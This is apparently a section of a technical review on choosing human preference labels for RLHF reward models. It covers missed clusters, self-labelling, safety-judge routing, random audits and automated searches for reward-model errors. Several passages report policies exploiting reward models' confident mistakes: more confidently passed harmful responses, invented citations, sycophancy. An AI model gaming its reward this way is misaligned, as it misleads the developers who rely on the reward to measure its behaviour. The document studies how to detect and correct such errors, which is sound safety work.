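Researchers found this problem in text classifiers long before RLHF. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, call it the missed cluster effect. Active learning quickly settles on the boundary an early version of the classifier draws between relevant and irrelevant documents, then refines it with labels from nearby documents. If the relevant documents form separate groups, the classifier can learn one group well and confidently reject another that it was not trained on.

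In experiments on Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents lay in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning. In one category, a classifier trained on every available label found 77% of the relevant documents, while one trained by 200 rounds of active learning found 54%. Of the documents the second classifier selected, 83% were relevant. In another category, everything it selected was relevant, but it found only 11% of the relevant documents, a failure that someone checking only its selections would have missed.

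The evidence from the Reuters experiments applies most directly to the nearest-to-half rule, which is close to the rule they used. An ensemble with random priors, or a posterior over weights, should give high uncertainty to a group of outputs whose embeddings differ from everything labelled so far. Das and colleagues' example with one unusual prompt depends on this. These estimates miss a group when its embeddings resemble those of labelled outputs but people's preferences about the two differ. The Reuters experiments also had no random baseline. For categories that made up a tiny fraction of the stories, random choice would have found hardly any relevant documents.

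Labels collected this way are also a poor test of the finished model. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, argue that the bias in an actively chosen training set makes it hard to tell whether a classifier has learned a class, and give evidence that no general and efficient correction exists. In the pool of 1,000 pairs, the 200 labels chosen by variance would provide a lot of information about the disputed pairs and none about the other 700.

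Attenberg and colleagues distinguish "known unknowns", cases where a model is unsure, from "unknown unknowns", where it is confident and wrong. They object that uncertainty sampling and query-by-committee, a precursor of ensemble disagreement, both direct labeling toward known unknowns and away from unknown unknowns. To see what these strategies miss, they paid people to find web pages that two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, would get wrong. In a quarter of the errors that people found, the model had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. A standard check, which sampled evenly across levels of confidence, mostly found errors where the model had been close to the right answer.

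Attenberg and colleagues found that the errors formed coherent areas that the classifiers had missed, rather than being isolated mistakes. If a reward model's errors did the same, a policy could exploit such an area repeatedly, but a few labels inside it might be enough to correct the rest.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues trace confident errors mainly to a mismatch between a model's training data and the cases it is later used on. They conclude that finding these errors requires outside input. Every policy update in RLHF produces such a mismatch.

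### When the model labels its own confident pairs

Some methods train on the model's own answer when it is confident. This can reinforce a mistake, whereas leaving the pair unlabelled adds no new evidence for it. ADPO, the method from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, uses the model's own label whenever its two implicit scores differ by more than a threshold. The main experiment set this threshold at 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 0.82.

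Self-labelling reinforces mistakes most strongly when the model is only moderately confident in them. On pair 3, where the model is very confident, a self-label for A pushes the scores apart with a strength of only 0.03. A human label for B would have a strength of 0.97, enough to outweigh 32 such self-labels. A self-label just past the threshold has a strength of 0.18. Twenty wrong self-labels would therefore have a combined strength of 0.6 if the model were as confident in each as it is on pair 3, and 3.6 if they all lay near the threshold.

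The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 62,000 pairs. ADPO used the dataset's labels for the uncertain pairs and its own labels for the rest. The table shows scores on two of the six benchmarks and the average over all six.

| Threshold | Labels used | School mathematics | Truthfulness | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16,000 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 58.1 |
| 1.3 | 24,000 | 24.4 | 47.6 | 58.6 |
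| 1.5 | 32,000 | 28.5 | 45.5 | 59.0 |
| 1.8 | 43,000 | 29.3 | 43.2 | 58.8 |
| No self-labels | 62,000 | 29.7 | 41.9 | 58.7 |

With a threshold of 1.5, ADPO slightly beat ordinary DPO on average while using about half the labels. Self-labelling the confident pairs contributed to this result, because a version that discarded them averaged only about 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels.

But the average combines opposite trends. As the model labelled more pairs itself, its truthfulness score rose and its mathematics score fell. At a threshold of 1.0, the mathematics score was well below the model's score of 27.9 before any preference training. The researchers suggest overfitting and unstable training as causes of ADPO's weaker results. Wrong self-labels are another possible cause, which could be tested by comparing the self-labels with the dataset's labels.

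ADPO grew out of APPO, which asks for a label when the uncertainty about a score difference, measured much like the s of the posterior over weights, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it adds no label and leaves the policy unchanged. If the true reward is linear in the features, APPO is guaranteed to keep the number of queries below a limit that does not grow with the number of rounds. The proof relies on low uncertainty implying a small error, which holds under that assumption and makes the first premise of the argument false there. ADPO replaces the uncertainty measure with the size of the predicted gap, which can be large on a pair that resembles nothing in the labelled data. The ADPO paper acknowledges that APPO's proof does not carry over.

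*CoAct* also trains on the model's own labels but reserves part of its budget for checking them. The model answers each question eight times. The most common answer becomes the preferred response, and the least common becomes the rejected one. A pair counts as reliable if its preferred response is common enough. CoAct warns that consistent errors are especially harmful because training on them reinforces the faulty reasoning. It therefore requests outside labels for the reliable-looking questions whose internal representations are farthest from those of questions the model has verifiably answered correctly.

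In the fourth round, with Llama3-8B, between 82% and 87% of the pairs selected in this way were wrong. GPT-5 provided the outside labels, using reference answers to mathematics and physics questions, so the test involved neither people nor matters of taste. Llama3-8B was also weak at these tasks, with an accuracy of 44% on school mathematics and 14% on competition problems even after training. Still, the correlation between consistency and accuracy on the test questions exceeded 0.95 in the same round, which shows that a measure of confidence can track accuracy closely overall and fail badly on an identifiable group of questions.

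A theorem in the paper supports mixing the two kinds of label. If N_o trusted labels are correct and each of N_ai self-labels is wrong with probability ε, below one half, then a policy trained only on the trusted labels falls short of the best policy by at least

√(1 + N_ai(1 − 2ε)²/N_o)

times as much as one trained on both. With 300 trusted labels and 3,000 self-labels of which 10% are wrong, the factor is 2.7. But the theorem assumes that every self-label has the same chance of being wrong. In a confidently wrong region, most of them are wrong in the same direction, and more self-labels then teach the mistake more thoroughly, even if only 10% are wrong overall.

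### The nearest direct evidence comes from safety judges

No published experiment has followed a confidently wrong region through a full loop of uncertainty-driven preference queries. The closest is *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, November 2026), a study of automated safety judges. Jev is a commercial model that estimates the probability p that a response is harmful. Developers can accept its verdict when it is confident and pass the rest to a stronger, more expensive judge. This method routes responses to a second judge rather than choosing preference queries, but in both cases only uncertain cases get further review.

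Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.93. On a test set with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11%. It never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all its confident mistakes were of the kind a policy could exploit. Two open safety classifiers, set to send the same share of cases onward, missed 15 and 16 of those 30 responses. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed only three or four.

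Getting more second opinions helped, as the third premise implies. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses from 11% to 1.9% of harmful responses. But it also increased the share of responses sent to the second judge from 19% to 63%, which defeats much of the purpose of routing.

Lee and colleagues then used the judge's output as the reward for training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the amount and share of passed harm in the first 50 training steps with those in the second half of training. The amount is the percentage of all responses to harmful prompts that were harmful and that the judge confidently passed. The share is the percentage of the harmful responses that the judge confidently passed. Their main reference for what counted as harmful was another model, Qwen3Guard.

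In eleven runs, the reward for a response to a harmful prompt was 1 − p. The amount of passed harm fell in all eleven, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The share rose in 37 of 44 comparisons across four definitions of harm. Four runs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model show the pattern and an exception to it. In the last two, the reward was 1 if p was below one half and 0 otherwise.

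| Reward | All harmful responses | Amount of passed harm | Share of harm that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.5% → 0.5% | 14% → 18% |
| 1 − p, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.7% → 1.3% | 13% → 32% |
| 1 or 0, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.4% → 3.9% | 14% → 24% |
| 1 or 0, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.0% → 3.7% | 10% → 30% |

In the first run, training removed 64% of the harm that Jev confidently passed and 72% of the rest, so confidently passed harm made up a larger share of what remained. This is milder than the worst case, in which training moves the policy towards the judge's mistakes.

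The yes-or-no reward produced that worse result in its second run, when harmful responses became a third less common overall but the confidently passed ones nearly doubled. Scores on HarmBench, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, also improved in both of these runs, so a developer who looked only at the usual safety measures would have accepted the reward.

In a human check, two people labelled 200 responses from late in two of the 1 − p runs. Of those that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13% were harmful according to the final human label. Lee and colleagues estimate that their reference models overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. The two labellers often disagreed, and they never both called the same confidently passed response harmful, so some of these cases may reflect real disagreement about what counts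 as harm rather than clear mistakes.

The same check suggests that a second opinion from another model would have added little. Ten confidently passed responses had a final label of harmful. The study's second judge caught none of them, and two much stronger models caught only one.

The judge in these experiments also stayed fixed. A preference-query loop would retrain the reward model on the labels for uncertain pairs, which could indirectly correct its confident mistakes or leave them as an even larger share of its remaining errors.

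### How the mistakes might still be corrected

Defenders of uncertainty-driven queries mostly dispute the fourth premise. A reward model generalises across pairs, so training it on a label for an uncertain pair can also change its prediction for a pair it was confident about.

Suppose a linear reward model scores responses on length and citation accuracy, with weights of 2 and 0.5, while people's true weights are 0.4 and 3. Response A is 2 units longer than B, but its citations are 1 unit less accurate. The model scores A higher by 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, while people's weights put B ahead by 3 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2. These are the same margins as in pair 3.

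The model scores two responses equally when the first is longer by 0.5 and less accurate by 2, so the nearest-to-half rule selects this pair. People almost always choose the second response. Each label lowers the weight on length slightly and raises the weight on citations by four times as much. Once the model predicts these labels as well as the true weights do, its weights are about 1.3 for length and 3.2 for citations. It now gives B a 0.64 chance of beating A, although nobody has labelled A against B. Before the weights reached these values, the prediction for A against B passed through one half, so the rule would have begun to select that pair directly.

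This works because the embedding records both features and the same two features explain both pairs. It would fail if the uncertain pairs never differed in their citations. Melo and colleagues needed far fewer labels on news summaries, a kind of text outside their pool, which shows that actively chosen labels can generalise. But they measured average accuracy and did not track confident mistakes separately.

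Another reply is that the policy's own outputs will reveal the mistake. If the reward model overrates invented citations, the policy will write more of them, and they will then appear in fresh candidates. On-policy queries have this advantage over queries from a fixed pool. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, agents exploited gaps in the reward model when all the queries came at the start of training.

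Showing people more flawed outputs is not enough, however, because a comparison reveals a flaw only if the other output lacks it. If the policy invents citations in a fraction a of its responses, a random pair contains exactly one such response with probability 2a(1 − a), which is about 10% when a is 5%, 50% when a is 50%, and only 2% when a is 99%. At that last rate, most pairs contain two responses with invented citations, and choosing between them provides no evidence against inventing citations.

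Random choice would select some of the mixed pairs while they are common. The variance rule would still rank them last if all the models agreed that the invented citations were better. It might select such pairs later, if the policy took the habit so far beyond the labelled data that the models began to disagree.

Comparisons between the policy's outputs can't reveal that the reward model underrates an answer if the policy no longer produces that answer. For example, if the reward model scores an honest "I don't know" too low, the policy stops writing it and guesses instead. Every later comparison is then between two guesses, so humans can't correct the score by choosing "I don't know".

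McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a related drawback of asking only about what a good policy does. They trained a simulated running robot together with a reward model, then froze the reward model and used it to train new robots from scratch. Giving the original robot more practice between queries, while keeping the number of comparisons the same, improved its own performance but made the new robots perform worse. Most of the comparisons then showed good running, so the researchers suspect that the reward model learned too little about the clumsy movements new robots start with. They found no significant effect of this kind in their simpler, grid-like environments.

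The same study supports a third reply, that an ensemble can remove some confident mistakes before any query. In one of the simple environments, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. It rarely visited the outer room, so few comparisons covered it, and a single reward network sometimes scored places there very highly. Some new agents trained on that network did better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, and some of these earned almost nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

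McKinney and colleagues explain that averaging shrinks false peaks. If one network of five overrates a place by 10 points and the other four score it correctly, the average overrates it by only 2. The networks mostly didn't share these errors, so their disagreement would probably have flagged them too. The labels were synthetic and the queries were random, so the experiment is evidence for training the policy on an average of several reward models, however the developer chooses the comparisons.

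## What can find confident errors, and what it costs

The simplest way to catch mistakes that an uncertainty estimate misses is to spend some labels without consulting it.

### Random audits

If a share p of pairs contains a particular error, the chance that n random pairs include none with that error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A 95% chance of finding the error at least once therefore requires about 150 labels if it affects 2% of pairs, and 3,000 if it affects 0.1%. If one person in ten sides with the model on such pairs, as on pair 3, the numbers rise to about 165 and 3,300.

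By the same arithmetic, if an audit of 300 random labels finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

Developers can find an error with fewer labels if they know where it would matter most. Suppose medical questions make up a tenth of all prompts, and the reward model makes a certain mistake on 1% of them and nowhere else. The overall error rate is 0.1%, so a uniform audit needs 3,000 labels. An audit that draws half its labels from medical prompts needs only 600, because 300 of them fall where the error rate is 1%.

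The raw error rate from such an audit, 3 errors in 600 labels or 0.5%, is too high. To correct it, the developer computes the rate within each group and weights it by the group's real share of prompts: 0.1 × 3/300 + 0.9 × 0/300 = 0.1%. Chatbot Arena reweights its votes for the same reason. The weighted estimate is unbiased whatever the sampling rates, as long as every group gets some labels.

This audit gives less certainty about ordinary prompts than a uniform one would. It checked 300 of them and found no errors, so their error rate could still be as high as 1%. A uniform audit of 600 prompts would have included 540 ordinary ones and, if it also found no errors among them, lowered that limit to about 0.6%.

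### Spreading queries over the embedding

Coverage rules choose pairs that lie far from each other, or from everything already labelled, in the model's embedding. BAL-PM's bonus for unfamiliar prompts is one example. A simple version sorts the pool into 100 clusters and labels one pair from each. If an error has a cluster to itself, 100 labels are enough to reach it, even if the cluster holds only 0.1% of the pool.

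The coverage rule can do worse than random choice when the embedding leaves out the relevant difference. Suppose a tenth of the pool consists of answers with citations, which all fall into one cluster because the embedding does not record whether the citations exist. The reward model prefers invented citations to real ones in 5% of the cluster's pairs. The coverage rule takes one pair from the cluster, so it has a 5% chance of finding the error. If 100 pairs were instead chosen at random for labeling, about ten would come from the cluster, and the chance of finding the error at least once would be 39%.

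Coverage therefore helps find mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of output, but it does little to find mistakes on outputs that resemble labelled ones, where a posterior or an ensemble also tends to be wrongly confident.

### Asking about pairs the model is sure of

An audit can also leave out the pairs that uncertainty-driven queries already cover. In the earlier pool of 1,000 pairs, the models were confident about 700 and wrong about 20 of those. Labeling pairs at random from the whole pool exposes one of these mistakes for every 56 labels, compared with one for every 39 if the audit samples only the 700 confident pairs.

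About 94 or 95 in every 100 answers agree with the model's prediction, and each of those changes the scores very little. The other five or six contradict it, but people also contradict correct predictions 3% of the time, so after one contradiction the probability that the model is wrong about the pair is 47%. If a second person independently contradicts the prediction, the probability rises to 96%. Only the contradicted pairs need a second opinion, which adds five or six answers per 100.

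A confirmed contradiction reveals an error that no acquisition rule based on disagreement could have predicted. It is evidence against every plausible model at once, and a developer who reads the two outputs may also see what the models fail to account for.

Rules that favour large predicted gaps, such as the margin rule and DeltaUCB, mostly select the pairs the model is most confident about. If the model is well calibrated, it is least often wrong about these pairs. At a gap of 5, the predicted preference is 0.993, so about one answer in 150 would contradict it. Sampling at random from all the pairs the model is confident about finds errors more slowly than these rules when the model is badly overconfident, but it also lets us estimate how often the model's confidence is misplaced.

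### A source of judgement outside the reward model

Some errors can be found without preference labels. A program that looks up every citation in a library database can check the whole pool and find invented citations even if they affect only one pair in 100,000. Such a verifier detects only the error it was built for, so someone must first suspect that some citations are invented.

A stronger AI judge can find more kinds of error but costs more per comparison. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested a way to use one sparingly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 6,800 human comparisons to read two responses together and predict which is better. Its uncertainty estimate is similar to the Laplace posterior described earlier, but uses cosine features computed from the embedding instead of the embedding itself.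 The estimate is higher for pairs farther from the training data. If it exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judges the pair. Otherwise, the reward model does.

The table compares this with sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random, and its figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly. The judge received 42.5% of pairs on RewardBench and 44.1% on RM-Bench, a harder test in which writing style often misleads reward models.

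| Test | Reward model alone | Random routing | Uncertainty routing | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 89.4 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| RM-Bench, average | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 |

On average, uncertainty is a better guide than chance. Sending a random 44% of RM-Bench pairs to the judge closed 45% of the accuracy gap between the reward model and the judge, while uncertainty routing closed 69%. The remaining 31%, or 6.2 points of accuracy, comes from mistakes the judge would have corrected on pairs where the reward model was confident, minus any it would have introduced.

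On safety prompts, the uncertainty estimate helped on RM-Bench but appears to have been no better than chance on RewardBench. Random routing did better than uncertainty routing on RewardBench, but it also beat the judge it called, which suggests luck. On average, random routing should have gained about 0.7 points there, close to the 0.6 that uncertainty routing gained.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies this way. When uncertainty routing sent 18% of comparisons to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of the time on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, compared with 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% with no judge. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so the RewardBench run lasted 609 seconds with uncertainty routing and 541 with random routing. Sending every pair to the judge took 1,113 seconds.

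Like uncertainty-driven preference queries, this method misses confident errors because it sends only uncertain pairs to the judge. Also sending a small random sample of confident pairs could catch some of these errors. At the RM-Bench threshold, sending 5% of the confident pairs would add fewer than three judge calls per 100 comparisons.

An outside judge also has to make different mistakes from the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that how strongly reward models favor values such as freedom or family depends on the base model they start from. This remained true when the researchers trained reward models on different base models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A judge built on the same base model may therefore confirm the reward model's errors. Judges from other families have their own biases. The second judge in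 Lee and colleagues' safety study, for example, caught none of the ten confident misses. *BiasScope* (2026) searches for judges' biases automatically.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two different kinds of outside reference, such as an exact answer checker and a separate AI judge. They compute each reward model's error against both references and multiply the two results. If the references' own errors are independent, those errors average out, leaving the models' true error, including the part they share. This worked in simulation. On real mathematics problems, a formal upper limit on the error was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers, because the allowance for sampling error was 0.61 and the estimated variance was only about 0.017. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.017 would take around 100,000 pairs. Finding an example of a shared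 error takes much less data than certifying that little shared error remains.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Since 2025, several groups have built automated searches for reward models' mistakes, much like the search that Attenberg and colleagues paid people to do. A search can find errors that are too rare for any affordable audit to catch, because it generates outputs designed to expose them.

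In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. They tested three leading reward models this way. Human raters compared a sample of these responses with ordinary ones, and in 79% to 100% of cases the reward model had ranked the response they judged worse first.

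Their results also help explain why uncertainty can look useful in one study and useless in another. In a simulated setting, where a larger reward model defined true quality, ensemble uncertainty had a correlation of −0.05 with quality on ordinary outputs and −0.70 on outputs from the search. Ensemble disagreement can therefore be a good warning sign for extreme outputs even when it is almost uncorrelated with quality on the outputs a policy normally writes.

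Bukharin and colleagues repaired the reward model by adding only about 1,000 pairs to its training data. In each pair, they assumed that an ordinary response was better than one found by the search, instead of asking people to compare them. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded, and policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, possibly because the examples were too alike. The whole procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Because the search depends on disagreement between two reward models, it misses errors that both of them make.

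Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, need only one reward model. They start from the 5% of training pairs that it ranks correctly with the greatest confidence. For each pair, they generate a good response that the model scores too low or a bad one that it scores too high. They are therefore searching for errors close to the model's most confident judgements, where a rule based on uncertainty would be least likely to search. Retraining with about 10% more pairs made the model more robust on average to changes such as padding and misspelling. Its accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. The corrections used no new human labels, though the researchers suggest that people could check the generated examples.

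*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts on which the policy and the reward model fail together. Its success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after both were repaired, but the search covers only the kinds of harm in its own list.

Other methods search for a description of the error instead of examples. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. The second bias is close to the invented citations in the running example.

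He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test such descriptions by rewriting responses. If a reward model is thought to give higher scores to responses with a certain habit, adding that habit to the lower-scored response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored response should lower its score. The researchers used the results of these tests to train a model to explain scores, and 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Most explanations still failed at least one test, so proposed explanations need to be tested.

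Rewriting shows what the reward model responds to, but not whether people would object. Testing whether they would takes few labels once the question is specific. Suppose nine people in ten prefer real citations to invented ones. If we collect ten comparisons between outputs that differ only in this respect, there is a 93% chance that at least eight will favour the real citations. If people had no preference, the chance would be about 5%. Ten labels can therefore be enough to test a suspicion, even if raising it through a random audit might take 3,000.

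After a search finds an error, the developer still needs a random sample, or a verifier that can check every output for that error, to measure how common it is in normal use.

### Asking about what earlier teaching left open

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) changes the uncertainty estimate and keeps the usual acquisition rule. It starts with a robot that has learned from demonstrations. Someone showing the robot how to carry coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but give little thought to how close it passes to people. The posterior can then concentrate on a misleading weight for distance to people, and an ordinary active learner wastes its first queries correcting it.

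Their method divides the features into those the person taught well, those left underspecified and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps the posterior for the first group, makes the prior flat for the second and holds the third near zero. It then uses mutual information to select comparisons that differ in the underspecified features.

The earlier reward model that gave citations a weight of 0.5 instead of 3 shows why this could help with confident errors. If the posterior is narrow around 0.5, comparisons about citations appear uninformative. Replacing that part of the posterior with a flat prior treats the weight as unknown, so the same rule selects comparisons about citations first.

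In simulations of a robot arm across 20 settings, the method increased reward over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the new prior improved what the robot learned from ten queries per task. Telling people which feature to focus on also helped, and combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

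The people in that study had an advantage because the researchers gave the system the correct list of underspecified features. In the simulations, wrongly flagging a well-taught feature discarded what the demonstrations had taught until new answers replaced it. When only one feature was missing, telling people to focus on it made performance peak early and then decline, because their answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

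The method also needs a list of candidate features from the start. A robot task may have a handful, but nobody can list everything people value in a written answer. If the list leaves out whether citations exist, the method will not generate questions about it.

### Splitting 1,000 labels

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 human labels and divides them between uncertainty-driven queries and a random audit. Assume that uncertainty-driven queries have a label efficiency of 1.5, as BAL-PM did on Reddit posts, and that they never select the confident errors. Audit labels also train the model, so each counts as one random label. With A audit labels, the total training value is equivalent to 1.5 × (1,000 − A) + A random labels. The last three columns show the chance that the audit includes at least one case of an error, depending on how common that error is.

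| Audit labels | Training value | Error in 2% of pairs | Error in 1% | Error in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1,450 | 87% | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 1,400 | 98% | 87% | 18% |
| 300 | 1,350 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 500 | 1,250 | Over 99% | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 63% |

Using the first 200 labels for auditing gives up 7% of the training value and makes it almost certain that the audit will include an error that affects 2% of pairs. Using the next 300 gives up another 10% and mainly helps find errors that affect about 1% of pairs or fewer. Even an audit that used the whole budget would miss an error affecting 0.1% of pairs more than a third of the time. If all such errors fell within a known tenth of the prompts, though, auditing only those prompts would give the odds of detection shown in the 1% column.

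An audit takes away more training value when uncertainty is better at choosing which outputs to compare. Moving 200 labels to the audit loses 13% of the training value at a label efficiency of 3, and 18% at 10. It loses nothing at 1, the efficiency that Gleave and Irving's results suggest for their summaries. The savings reported with human labels are mostly small, so a developer who relies on people loses little training value by auditing.

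The audit should also reserve some labels for follow-up. In the earlier pool, 200 random labels would turn up about eight contradictions. Getting a second opinion on each would take about eight more labels and confirm about three real mistakes. If those three visibly have something in common, the developer can use another ten labels to test whether the pattern holds, then write or search for training pairs that target it. The developer should record the error rate before the model trains on the audit labels, because they no longer measure it fairly afterward.

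### Mistakes that the human judges share

All of these calculations treat people's choices as correct. If raters can't tell that a citation is invented and prefer the answer because of it, their labels will agree with a reward model that makes the same mistake. A random audit then won't reveal the error, and further queries will strengthen the preference. No acquisition rule can fix this, because the labels themselves are wrong.

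Some known biases may have this origin. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post from OpenAI, warns that reward models can absorb unintended biases, including sycophancy, from large and noisy sets of human judgements. If raters enjoy flattery or trust a confident tone, more labels from the same people won't correct the bias.

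Better-equipped judges might find confident errors, but they would need more time. If checking the citations raises the time per comparison from five minutes to thirty, the hours needed for 1,000 ordinary labels produce only 167 checked ones. By the 3/p rule, that is enough to find an error that occurs in about 1.8% of pairs.
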